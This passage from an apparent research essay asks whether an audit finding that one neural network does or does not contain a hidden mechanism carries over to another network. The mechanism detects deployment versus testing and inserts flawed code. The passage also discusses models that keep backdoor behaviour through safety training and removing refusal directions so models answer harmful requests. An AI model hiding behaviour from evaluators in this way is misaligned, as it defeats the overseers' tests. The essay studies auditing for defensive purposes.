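A low rate may still be too high for a developer who trains many networks. Dijkstra points out that if each of a large program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like pᴺ, which is close to zero unless p is extremely close to 1. Similarly, if each of ten independently trained networks has a 90% chance of being free of M, the chance that all ten are free of it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance for all ten is about 90%.

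### When most networks have the mechanism

If M is common, the asymmetry can reverse, because finding M is the expected result and provides little information. Suppose p = 0.9 and r is still 0.5. A perfect audit that finds M in A raises the probability that B has M from 0.90 to 0.95, while one that finds A lacks M lowers it to 0.45.

Some mechanisms probably are this common. In all five models they searched, He and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal, so finding one in another similar model would be no surprise. If a thorough search of a similar model showed that it refused harmful requests without any such direction, researchers would have reason to doubt whether the next model had one. The claim that absence transfers worse than presence is therefore about rare mechanisms, and it applies to dangerous ones only if they are rare.

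Nobody knows the base rate of M. Someone who thinks that nearly all sufficiently capable networks will develop it should expect to learn more from a clean result than from a positive one if the audit is perfect. But this depends on the audit being good, because one that misses many cases will often come back clean even if nearly all networks have M. With the earlier sensitivity of 0.6 and false-positive rate of 1%, a clean result lowers the estimate for B only from 0.90 to about 0.84, and a positive one raises it to about 0.95.

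The developer's practical problem also remains after the reversal. A perfect clean audit of A may be very informative when p = 0.9, but it still leaves a 45% chance that B contains M, which is far too high for any sensible developer to deploy B.

### What passing the same tests adds

None of these calculations include the fact that A and B give identical results on the developer's 10,000 tests. That agreement might seem relevant, and might even seem to justify reusing the audit of A for B.

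But if the tests settle whether a network has M, B's own results are enough to show that B lacks it, and the developer didn't need to audit A. If the tests don't settle this, a network can pass whether or not it has M, so B's passing does not justify applying A's clean result to B.

The developer in our example faces the second situation, because M detects whether the network is in real use and stays inactive under test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that test performance cannot put an upper limit on the risk in such a case, because a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They think behavioural evidence is enough to show that a model has a capability, and often adequate for narrower matters such as demographic bias, but not enough to show that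 a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

He and colleagues give an exact example of this. They built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a simple chain in which each unit copies the one before it. At a chosen delay after the input, the two systems have exactly the same probability of producing each output, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay gives no evidence about which system one has, however many trials one runs. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials. The example is artificial, and reading the output at another delay might distinguish the systems. M differs because it affects outputs on some inputs, but if none of those inputs is among the 10,000, the tests are just as uninformative about M.

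A developer could object that real tests are rarely all or nothing, and might catch some versions of M but miss others. Suppose a network with M has a 20% chance of passing all the tests, and a network without M always passes. With a base rate of 10%, the proportion of passing networks that have M is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%. That is considerably lower than 10%, and the tests on B justify it without any audit of A. If r = 0.5, a perfect audit that finds no M in A would then lower the risk for B from 2.2% to 1.1%.

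So the tests can be useful, but in the model they change p, not r. They make M less likely in any network that passes, including B. To halve the remaining risk, the developer has to assume, and justify, an even chance that B shares A's realization. Identical test results might justify that assumption if networks that behave alike usually also work alike, but whether they do is an empirical question, which the test results cannot settle on their own.

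The same difficulty affects positive findings. If the tests don't settle whether M is present, B's passing them doesn't show that B shares the circuit found in A. But a reasonable chance that B has M is enough to justify looking for it. To deploy B unexamined because A's audit was clean, the developer needs to know that the similarity holds.

### Shared training instead of shared behaviour

The best way out of the dilemma is to link A and B by their training instead of their test results. If the developer used the same design, the same kind of data and the same training procedure for both, then whatever led A to develop without M probably affected B too. This argument is reasonable, and it would work just as well without the 10,000 tests. Biologists rely on something similar when they dissect one animal to learn about its species.

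How well it works depends on how closely the recipe determines the mechanism. He and colleagues tested five language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The models shared the design of GPT-2 small and the same recipe, and differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. With a success threshold of 90%, every model needed two attention heads. With a threshold of 95%, some needed two and others three.

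The recipe therefore did not fully determine the models' internal organisation. A shared recipe might still determine whether B has M, because having two heads instead of three is a much smaller difference than having a circuit for a task or having none. All five models had a small circuit that carried the answer, but they needed one to predict text well, and it's unclear whether M would be as useful in training. If M were only one of several ways to get the same training score, networks might develop it or not by chance.

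Successors also seldom come from exactly the same recipe. A developer usually trains B to improve on A, so they change the data, the size or the training procedure. Any of these changes could alter the rate at which the recipe produces M. The 300 clean networks from the old recipe would then bound only the old rate, and the developer would need a separate argument that the new rate was no higher.

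The link is much closer if the developer made B by training A further. For this case it helps to replace r with two numbers: k, the probability that M survives the further training if A has it, and g, the probability that the further training creates M if A lacks it. Then

P(B has M | result) = k × P(A has M | result) + g × [1 − P(A has M | result)].

If k = 0.95 and g = 0.01, the probability that B has M is about 0.83 after a positive result from the imperfect audit of A and about 0.05 after a clean one. About four-fifths of the risk after a clean result comes from the chance that the audit missed M in A, and the rest comes from the chance that the further training creates M. If the audit was perfect, the risk after a clean result is g.

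The models that kept their hidden behaviour through safety training suggest that k can be high. A clean audit of A provides little information about g, because g depends on the new training. Training A for one more day on ordinary text might change almost nothing, whereas long training that rewards the network for passing tests could teach it to detect them.

The developer can reduce this uncertainty by examining what changed. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that outside evaluators have access to internal evidence, including comparisons of a model before and after training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly lists "changes that invalidate prior findings" among the things auditors should be able to detect with full access to a company's systems and information. Such a comparison may well take less work than a full audit, because the auditor can concentrate on the parts of A that the new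 training altered. But it requires the auditor to look inside B, which the developer had hoped to avoid.

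## Objections that presence transfers no better and that some absences do transfer

There are two objections to this argument. One is that if the next network may work quite differently from the first, finding the mechanism in the first shouldn't tell us much about the next either. The other is that we are sometimes rightly confident that a system nobody has examined lacks something, because we know why it would be missing.

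### Jade and the argument for symmetry

Critics of positive findings can borrow an argument from the philosophy of mind. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, discusses jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have looked at millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then discover from their records that every piece was jadeite. They still have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they can no longer be confident that jade in general is green.

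Kim describes the problem as a failure of projectibility. A generalisation is projectible if observing things that fit it gives us reason to expect the next case to fit. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates this failure with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped each of 50,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus", so they seem to confirm that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus. That would imply that it helps people with lupus, but the data may not include a single lupus patient.

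One might object that we can split any category in this way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet we can still learn that emeralds are green. Kim agrees, and replies that an "or" in the description does no harm by itself but causes trouble when the things on either side of it are too different for us to learn about one from the other.

Kim's real target is pain. Many philosophers think that pain is a functional kind, meaning that a state counts as pain because of its typical causes and effects, whatever it consists of physically. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks we shouldn't expect the same of Martians, whose pain has a completely different physical basis, since the law holds for humans only because of how human brains are wired. He argues that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the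 physical state that realizes it. If those states have little in common, there can be separate theories of human pain and Martian pain, but no unified theory of pain. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, similarly concludes that if psychological terms name functional properties that different mechanisms can realize, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology have to be different sciences.

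M is also a functional kind, because we defined it by what it does and not by which components do it. Suppose the developer's training recipe produces two sorts of network that pass the same tests but work very differently inside, and all twenty networks audited so far belong to one sort. Whether the auditors found M in all twenty or in none of them, they have good evidence about that sort but no evidence about the other. In the probability model, this is the case where r = 0 and the recipe's overall rate of M gives no information about B's sort, so neither result changes the estimate for B.

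The problem also affects what auditors learn about M itself. They might find that M in A survives safety training but stops working when they remove one attention head. Both facts could depend on A's particular circuit. If B has M, its circuit might have a backup for that head, or safety training might remove M easily.

### Gresham's law and Fodor's reply

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gives the best-known argument for why generalisations can survive a change of mechanism. His example is Gresham's law, according to which people hoard intrinsically valuable money and spend money that has the same face value but is worth less in itself. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, illustrates it with Germany in the 1920s, where people hoarded gold as the government introduced large quantities of paper money. Money can be strings of shells, banknotes or a signature on a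 cheque, and it would be astonishing if these shared an interesting physical property, but they may still all obey Gresham's law. Fodor holds that whether such events are physically alike is often irrelevant to whether a generalisation about them is true, or how well the evidence confirms it.

Fodor thinks it is better to keep a general category, such as money, and accept exceptions to its laws, which we can often explain by looking at the mechanism in the particular case. If economists treated each physical form of money as a separate kind, they could avoid exceptions, but only because they would have no general laws left.

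Kim replies that if, as a matter of natural law, pain always occurs together with one of its possible physical realizers, then "pain" and the long list of realizers pick out exactly the same cases, and it is hard to see how one could support induction and the other not. Block points out that this requires an objective notion of evidence, because someone might have good evidence about pain without knowing what the realizers are. Fodor's response to Kim in *Special sciences* (1997) is roughly that evidence supports a generalisation under a particular description. As Loewer explains, the evidence need not give the same support when we replace a term with another that covers the same things. Kim had already considered this kind of reply and thought that it identified the problem without solving it.

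Fodor also argues that the success of the sciences outside physics suggests that there are reliable regularities among things with very different physical mechanisms, though he admits that he cannot explain why there are any. Loewer finds Fodor's metaphysical picture immensely implausible, since an additional set of basic laws seems redundant if the laws of physics already determine what happens. A milder view is that economics and psychology describe patterns that physics produces, in terms that physics doesn't use. That would be enough for an auditor, who wants to know which patterns hold across different mechanisms and doesn't need to settle the metaphysics.

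The pattern might hold for money because people prefer to keep the more valuable money, whatever it is made of. Training may play a similar role for networks. It pushes them all towards good scores, so a generalisation about what produces good scores plausibly holds for networks with different mechanisms. Training doesn't similarly push networks to make M depend on one attention head, so we have less reason to expect that dependence to carry over to other networks.

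Fodor's reply also supports transferring findings of presence more than findings of absence. His generalisations have exceptions, and a warning remains useful despite far more exceptions than an assurance of safety does.

Kim's argument doesn't show that every functional kind is like jade either. He accepts that neuroscientists can study people in general because people's brains seem similar enough, which he regards as a fortunate fact that could have been otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that neuroscientists study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision, which would make little sense if the mechanisms had nothing in common. Their success is evidence that the mechanisms are similar. But macaques and humans have a common ancestor, unlike two networks trained from different random weights, so we need separate evidence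 about whether networks are more like emeralds or jade.

### What remains of a positive finding

The symmetry objection is right that B may lack M even if the auditor finds M in A. Fodor's reply gives a reason to think some findings will generalise, but doesn't show whether this one will.

But the finding still proves that networks of this kind can have M, and it gives the auditor something to look for in B. Neither use depends on projectibility. Someone who has found one piece of jadeite similarly knows that a green stone sold as jade can be jadeite, and can look up how to test the next stone without assuming that it will be jadeite too. A clean audit of A gives the auditor of B no comparable lead.

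The hypothesis can mislead if the auditor makes it too specific. Jadeite is denser than nephrite, so someone who tested for jade by looking for jadeite's density would reject every piece of nephrite, which is also jade. Similarly, an auditor who searched B only for a copy of A's circuit could miss a version of M that works differently. The auditor would be safer also looking for what any version of M has to do, such as distinguishing real use from testing and passing that information to whatever writes the code. This broader search takes more work but relies less on A and B being alike.

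### Absence by search and absence by cause

Another objection is that some absences do transfer. If an engineer inspects a house for gas leaks and finds none, we learn little about the house next door. But if nobody in the village has any gas, we can conclude that there are no gas leaks next door without going inside, and we can conclude the same about a house that will be built there next year.

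In the first case, the engineer established absence by search. In the second, we have an absence that we can explain by a cause. The reasoning has this form:

- every network with property Q lacks mechanisms of kind M;
- B has property Q;
- so B lacks mechanisms of kind M.

If both premises are true, the conclusion is certain, however different A and B are inside. The argument can be very useful when Q is much easier to check than M. The objection is therefore right that some absences transfer, and they can transfer better than any positive finding, which gives only a probability that B has M.

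But A is not part of the argument. An audit of A might have led somebody to suspect that Q prevents M, but once they have shown that it does, they only need to check B for Q. They have to check properly, because a single gas bottle in the kitchen would undermine the reasoning about the village. The argument therefore depends on whether there is a property Q that both rules out M and is easy to verify.

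### What an architecture cannot compute

The most secure causes come from mathematics. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved limits on what any transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute. Such a network processes all the positions in its input in parallel but goes through its layers one after another, so a longer input gives it more to process but no more steps in which to do it.

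Their theorem makes this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. (These circuits are unrelated to the circuits that researchers find in trained networks.) The theorem shows that a family of threshold circuits can reproduce the transformer's computation, with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Computer scientists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

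For example, suppose somebody rearranges five numbered cups on a table n times. The task is to say where each cup ends up, given the list of rearrangements. This is easy to do one rearrangement at a time, but there is no known way to do it in a fixed number of parallel steps for every n. The task is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰. If the two classes are different, no family of TC⁰ circuits can solve it for every n, so no fixed-depth transformer can either.

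The result assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as n grows and that the numbers inside the network have at most a constant multiple of log n bits of precision. It also assumes that the network answers immediately, because the difficulty disappears if the network can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement and read it back. The conclusion about the cups also depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

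If these conditions hold, the limit applies to A, B and every other network of the same type, whatever its training, so this absence transfers perfectly. However, the theorem concerns what happens as inputs get longer without limit. Each network must get some sequence of rearrangements wrong at some length, but the theorem doesn't specify that length, which might be far beyond any input the network will ever receive.

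M also seems much too simple for a theorem like this to exclude. It has to recognise a few cues and then make a subtle change to some code, and neither requires a long series of dependent steps. The models in the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024 did something very similar, so no theorem can rule that out for every network with their architecture. Finding a mechanism in one network is thus enough to show that mechanisms of its kind can't be ruled out this way.

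An incapacity result could still be useful against more elaborate dangers. If a harmful plan required a very long chain of reasoning, a fixed-depth network might be unable to carry it out without writing down intermediate steps. The developer would then have text to monitor, although people might not be able to understand it.

### What the training data left out

A network also can't use information it never had. Suppose that after training A and B, the developer generates a random 128-bit password and keeps it secret. Either network could contain a mechanism that responds to that password and no other only by luck, and the chance that any one guess matches is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. We can know this without examining either network, because it is true of every network whose training was independent of the password.

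The argument fails if the password leaks into B's training data. It also doesn't rule out a mechanism that responds to every random-looking string, including the password.

M is a harder case, because the cues it might use, such as dates and customers' names, are spread widely through ordinary text. The developer could try to remove everything about how people test networks, but would then be relying on another absence claim, that no document in the data explains how to recognise a test. A computer can search the whole dataset for a particular string, but it is much harder to search for every passage that conveys an idea.

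If there are a million relevant documents and the developer's filter catches 99.9% of them, a thousand remain. The network might also work out the missing information from other documents, or users might supply it in their prompts. Filtering could usefully make M less likely, but it would not give the developer the certainty of the password example.

One practical advantage is that people can read B's training data without understanding B's mechanisms. If the developer has evidence that a certain kind of document is necessary for M to develop, checking B's data for such documents may be much easier than auditing B. The developer would still have to obtain that evidence and repeat the check each time the data changed.

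### A proof that covers many networks

A verifier could also try to prove that every network whose weights are close enough to A's is safe, rather than only A. The developer could then subtract A's weights from B's to see whether B is close enough for the proof to cover it.

A simple network shows how this could work. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each input x is between −1 and 1. Suppose that an output above 1 would be dangerous, and that A's output never goes above 0.6. If B's weights differ from A's by d₁, …, dₙ, then on any input their outputs differ by at most |d₁| + … + |dₙ|. So if these differences add up to less than 0.4, B is safe as well. The proof covers every input in the range and every network whose weights are this close to A's, however it was trained.

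This proof is hard to apply to large networks because they have so many weights. If B had a billion weights and each differed from A's by only a millionth, the differences would add up to 1,000, far more than the 0.4 that the proof allows. A better proof might allow larger changes, but it would also have to cover many layers, where a small change in one can have larger effects in the next. The auditor would also need a mathematical definition of the danger, and "writes code with hidden flaws" is much harder to define than "outputs a number above 1".

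If the developer made B by training A slightly further, B might conceivably stay within a region of useful size, but a network trained from new random weights almost certainly would not. Even a copy of A with its hidden neurons reordered could fall outside the region, although it would compute the same outputs.

### What recent guarantees for circuits cover

Researchers have recently started to produce formal guarantees about circuits, which might sound like the proof the developer needs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) aims to prove that a circuit is faithful, meaning it gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network when the other components are held fixed. Researchers usually test faithfulness on a sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues prove it for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from some given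 images.

Let f(z) be the output of the whole network on input z, and let g(z) be the output when only the circuit C runs normally and fixed values replace the activations of everything else. If Z is the region and δ is the largest difference the researchers will accept, they want to show that

for every z in Z, ‖g(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ.

To do this, they connect a copy of the circuit to the same inputs as the original network and use neural network verification software to check whether any input in Z could make the two outputs differ by more than δ. If the software proves that none could, the guarantee holds for the whole region. They use a related method for the values that replace the rest of the network, checking every set of activations that inputs in a chosen region could produce instead of trying a few replacements. In their experiments on vision models, circuits that researchers had found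 by sampling could become unfaithful after even infinitesimal changes.

This is a substantial improvement on sampling because it holds for every input in Z. An auditor who also understood the circuit well enough to show that it was harmless throughout Z could conclude that A's outputs stayed within δ of harmless ones there. But the inputs that activate M may be far from the ones the auditor chose.

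A proof that one circuit is faithful doesn't rule out other faithful circuits. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network combines all six with ⊕, and the result is always x₂. The first component alone gives the same result, and so do the second and fourth together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The network therefore has two perfectly faithful circuits with no component in common.

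*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. To find the circuit for a concept such as "African crocodile", researchers start with a set of crocodile pictures. Changing a few of the pictures may give them a different circuit, so it is hard to know whether they have found how the network represents crocodiles or just something about those pictures.

Their method randomly deletes examples from the set, searches for a circuit using what remains, and repeats this many times. It certifies that a component is in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a chosen proportion τ of these trials, and certifies that it is out if the search omits it in more than τ of them. Otherwise it gives no verdict. When each example is deleted with probability p, the verdicts stay the same, with a stated level of confidence, for any r changes to the original set,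 where r is log(1.5 − τ) / log p rounded down. (This r is not the earlier probability that B shares A's realization.) If τ and p are both 0.9, r is 4, so the researchers can add, remove or replace any four examples without changing a certified verdict.

In the crocodile example, the method kept a neuron that responded to teeth and left one that responded to birds undecided. Anani and colleagues also tested it on GPT-2 small and several vision models. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than circuits from the usual methods, used up to 80% fewer components, and worked better on unfamiliar kinds of images. This is good evidence that stability helps remove accidental parts of a circuit. But certifying that a component is out shows only that the search would still leave it out if someone slightly changed the examples, so the component could still be part of something dangerous.

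Neither guarantee covers a differently trained network. Hadad and colleagues vary the input and the replacement activations, and Anani and colleagues vary the dataset, but both keep the network's weights fixed. Getting either guarantee for B would require running the method again on B.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have long faced a similar problem when they use animals to learn about people. *Brute Science* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996) argues that we can't simply assume a result in rats holds for humans, because differences between the species may affect it. To rule out such differences, we would have to study the relevant mechanism in humans, and if we could do that, we wouldn't need the rats. The book accepts that animal experiments can suggest hypotheses about humans. By the same reasoning, a positive finding about A can only suggest hypotheses about other networks.

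The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle. To use the audit of A, the developer needs to know that B resembles A in the respects that matter for M. The obvious way to find out is to examine B's mechanisms, which is the work the developer hoped the audit of A would save.

Steel proposed a solution in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. He argued that if we understand a mechanism well in one species, we can identify the stages at which another species is likely to differ and compare only those. If every earlier difference that matters would also show up at a late stage, we can check that stage and skip the earlier ones.

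One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce in nuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are much more resistant. Some liver enzymes convert aflatoxin into a reactive form that can damage DNA, while others neutralise this form, which mice do especially well. Humans are more like rats in this respect, so rats are the better guide to humans. Scientists could reach this conclusion without deliberately giving anyone cancer or showing that rats and humans are alike in every way.

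Suppose an auditor wants to apply the same approach to networks. The auditor has found M in A and can divide it into stages: some components detect cues, others combine them into a signal that the network is in real use, and others use this signal to change the code. The auditor would then need to know where networks like A and B tend to differ. Biologists have extensive experience comparing species and know how the species are related. Interpretability researchers would need a similar record of comparisons between trained networks. They would also need a way to tell which components of B correspond to a given stage in A, which is much easier if the developer made B by fine-tuning A.

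Finding the signal for real use in B would give the auditor a good reason to look at what the signal does. Not finding it would be less informative, because some versions of M might not produce it. For example, B might change the code in response to individual cues without combining them. To rule that out, the auditor would have to show that no other route leads from the cues to the code, which is an absence claim about B.

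If the auditor searched A and didn't find M, Steel's method can't be applied directly, because there is no mechanism to divide into stages. The developer would first have to find out why A lacks M. If, for example, A's training never rewarded it for behaving differently under test, they could compare B's training with A's at the points where such a reward was most likely to appear.

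## What it costs to establish presence and absence in one network

An auditor has to establish a claim about network A before it can transfer to network B. He and colleagues have worked out what a finite number of experiments can establish about a network's mechanism and how many experiments it takes. They established quite a few negatives, so absence claims don't all fail in A, as they would if the common saying that nobody can prove a negative were true. But all of the negatives they established were much narrower than "nothing of kind M is here".

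### The price of a claim

They use certificates, which are procedures for asserting a claim with a stated limit, α, on the probability of asserting it falsely. The limit must hold whatever the network's true mechanism is and whenever the experimenter decides to stop. In most of their experiments, α is 5%.

Take the claim that a certain set of attention heads carries the answer to a task more than 90% of the time. Each trial is an interchange intervention on a new pair of prompts, which either succeeds or fails. If the true success rate is 94%, the nearest situation in which the claim would be false is a success rate of 90%, so the experimenter needs enough trials to tell 94% from 90%. Write μ for the true rate and τ for the threshold. The average evidence from one trial is then

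kl(μ, τ) = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − τ)],

which comes to about 0.0102 here. To assert the claim with at most a 5% chance of error, the experimenter has to gather a total of about ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. That takes at least 3.0/0.0102, or about 293 trials, on average.

The general version allows for different kinds of experiment. Let θ be the true mechanism, let θ′ be any mechanism that would make the claim false, and let w be the share of trials that the experimenter spends on each kind of experiment a. The information distance is

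D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ w(a) · KL(a; θ, θ′) ],

where KL(a; θ, θ′) is the average evidence that one trial of experiment a gives for θ over θ′. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the distances may approach without reaching.) In other words, the experimenter chooses the mix of experiments that best separates the true mechanism from its nearest rival, and D* is how much each trial then separates them. He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. They also give a procedure that learns the best mix as it goes and gets as close as one likes to this bound as α shrinks.

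Claims that are only just true take the most trials to establish. The minimum rises from 293 trials to about 1,260 at a success rate of 92% and to about 5,230 at 91%, so halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. In simulated audits of a small recurrent network, with 42 sets of units to choose from, the median numbers of trials at these three distances were about 1,300, 5,800 and 22,500.

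### When no amount of data helps

If D* is zero, a certificate will assert the claim at most 5% of the time, however many trials the experimenter runs. A certificate depends only on the data. If a rival mechanism that makes the claim false would produce exactly the same data as the true mechanism, the certificate will assert the claim equally often for both, and it must do so at most 5% of the time for the rival.

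The recurrent network and the chain that give the same outputs at a chosen delay are an example of this. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has none. Integrated information measures how much the constraints a system's current state places on its past and next states depend on the connections between its parts.

In the recurrent network, each of four units computes, with some errors, whether an odd number of the other three were on. After two updates, the starting state of every unit except the input has entered the calculation twice and cancelled out. The output then depends only on the input and noise, and it matches the input 57.8% of the time. The chain copies the input twice, and He and colleagues set its error rate so that its output matches the input equally often. An experimenter limited to a two-update delay can therefore never establish that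 the recurrent network is integrated.

This particular experiment can't distinguish the networks, but an internal recording or a reading at another delay would, so the experimenter can solve the problem by choosing a better experiment. For mechanism M, a better experiment might use an input that activates it, but the auditor may not know what such an input looks like.

Partial access to a network's internals can leave the same problem. In one four-unit network, He and colleagues recorded only three units after one update. The data were compatible with any integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits, and the maximum for a four-unit system is 1.21. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, recordings of any length could determine only the product of the hidden units' reliabilities (on a scale where 0 means that a unit ignores its inputs and 1 means that it makes no errors). Reliabilities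 of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore could not be told apart from 0.50 and 0.64. Setting one hidden unit directly could distinguish the two pairs. An auditor whose dictionary lacks a feature may similarly have plenty of data that have nothing to do with the missing feature.

A claim can also be true by a comfortable margin and still take a very large number of observations to certify. Integrated information can jump when the network changes slightly, because it is defined by choosing a way to divide the system on one criterion and then measuring a different quantity. He and colleagues followed a network towards such a jump. The claim that it had more than 0.5 bits of integrated information was true by at least 0.39 bits throughout, yet the median number of observed updates needed to certify it rose from 24,000 to 176 million. The size of a circuit has similar jumps, because researchers select the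 sets of heads that pass a threshold and then report the size of the smallest set.

### Finding a set of heads that works

He and his colleagues then audited seven language models trained to follow instructions, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The three tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, recalling a country's capital, and answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object. Not every model did every task, which left 16 combinations of model and task.

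For each combination, they first swapped each attention head individually on 256 pairs of prompts, then built promising sets from the 32 heads with the largest effects (24 for the largest model). They tried the best sets on up to 4,000 more pairs. Before starting the live trials, they wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads suffice" for seven thresholds between 50% and 98%, the sets they would test, and how much work they expected each certificate to take. Each live trial used a newly drawn pair of prompts. Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for interpretability researchers to make falsifiable, reproducible claims, and a claim registered in this way is a good example.

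He and colleagues audited 223 claims and certified 220 of them, using between 32 and 45,329 live trials for each. The number of trials fell within the range they had predicted for 89% of the certified claims. They then tested every certified set on thousands of new pairs, and every set had a success rate above its threshold. The three claims they could not certify all came from the smallest model at the 98% threshold. Their sets succeeded in 98.04% to 98.10% of trials, so these claims may well have been true, but 200,000 trials each were not enough to show it.

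The number of possible sets hardly affected the work required. For some claims there were about 10²⁶ sets of the permitted size, but the auditors only had to confirm that one worked. In their certificate, they give each proposed set a share of the permitted error, with larger shares for earlier proposals, and count only the trials they run after proposing it. They can search however they like, because a bad search wastes time but doesn't make a false claim more likely to pass.

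The range of 32 to 45,329 trials covers only confirming a circuit after someone has found a good candidate. The searches and preliminary tests took about 8 million more interventions, or half a million for each combination of model and task, compared with about 335,000 live trials for all 220 certificates together. However, the search interventions took less compute to run because they reused stored activations, and one search served many claims.

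Refusal took still less work. In each of the five models where they found a refusal direction, He and colleagues needed 120 to 200 live trials to certify that removing it makes the model answer more than 90% of harmful requests without refusing. The search and preliminary tests before that took about 4,000 to 6,000 generated responses. They also certified the converse claim that adding a direction of this kind makes the models refuse harmless requests. The models refused between 94.5% and 99.8% of them. A response counted as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its first 12 tokens, so a model that began helpfully and declined later would have counted as complying.

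### Ruling out every smaller set

To certify that no set smaller than three heads works, the auditors have to test every single head and every pair.

Most of these tests need very few trials. If a pair of heads succeeded at least 90% of the time, it would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to rule it out. He and colleagues needed 672 to 2,560 trials to rule out all the single heads in a model. In the models small enough to test every pair, ruling out all 56,280 to 165,600 pairs took about 110,000 to 330,000 trials. They certified all 118 absence claims they tried, using about 2.3 million trials in total.

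To establish absence, the auditors must test every pair on the list, but they don't need a stricter standard of evidence when the list is long. The claim "no pair works" is false only if some pair does work, so the auditors can reach it wrongly only by mistakenly ruling out that pair. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many other pairs there are.

The length of the list is what makes absence expensive. Two of the models have 336 attention heads. If every set fails twice and the auditors then move on, the costs are:

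| Heads in the set | Number of sets | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 672 |
| 2 | 56,280 | 112,560 |
| 3 | 6,265,840 | about 12.5 million |
| 4 | 521,631,180 | about 1 billion |
| 5 | about 35 billion | about 69 billion |

He and his colleagues did the work in the first two rows, and the other rows follow from the same arithmetic. If adding heads to a set never lowered its success rate, one failed set of 50 heads would rule out every smaller set inside it, and an auditor could skip many tests. But heads can counteract each other, so the auditor would first have to show that this never happens in the network.

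In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, three heads were sufficient for recalling capitals. Confirming this took 100 live trials, while ruling out all single heads and pairs took about 115,000. The average search took more trials than that, so establishing presence took fewer trials only if the search is left out. A second researcher who was given the names of the three heads could skip the search and confirm the first result in about 100 trials, but would have to repeat nearly all of the 115,000 to check the second. For sets of three or more heads, establishing absence would take far more trials than even a very thorough search of the kind He and colleagues used.

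Finding a working set can also take many trials. On the sentences about Mary and John, one version of GPT-2 small has a pair of heads that succeeds 97.5% of the time, and certifying that two heads suffice at the 90% threshold took a median of 391 trials. In another version, the best pair succeeds only 90.5% of the time, and certifying the same claim took about 73,000 trials.

### Equal accuracy and different circuits

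When the auditors have certified both that k heads suffice and that no smaller set does, they know the exact size of the smallest circuit. This happened in 6 of the 16 combinations at the 90% threshold. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models each needed exactly three. An exact size relies on two or three certificates, so its chance of error can be as high as 10% or 15%.

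The original GPT-2 small also needs three heads for the sentences about Mary and John, while the five versions that share one later training recipe need two. All six models are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The original's best pair of heads succeeds only 46.6% of the time, so this difference doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

He and colleagues followed one of the later versions through the second half of its training, with the threshold at 95%. Its best pair of heads succeeded 95.8% of the time at first, then fell to about 94%, and finally rose to 96.3%. The smallest circuit that met the threshold therefore went from two heads to three and back to two, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. An auditor who had ruled out every pair in the middle of training would have been wrong about the finished model, even though the best pair's success rate moved by less than three percentage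 points.

### What made these absences provable

People can prove negatives about neural networks, up to a stated chance of error. He and colleagues, for example, established for several models that no pair of attention heads carries the answer in at least 90% of cases. To do this, they first had to specify a finite list of candidates, a task with a program for generating prompts, an intervention that either succeeds or fails, and a threshold. The claim "A contains nothing of kind M" includes none of these.

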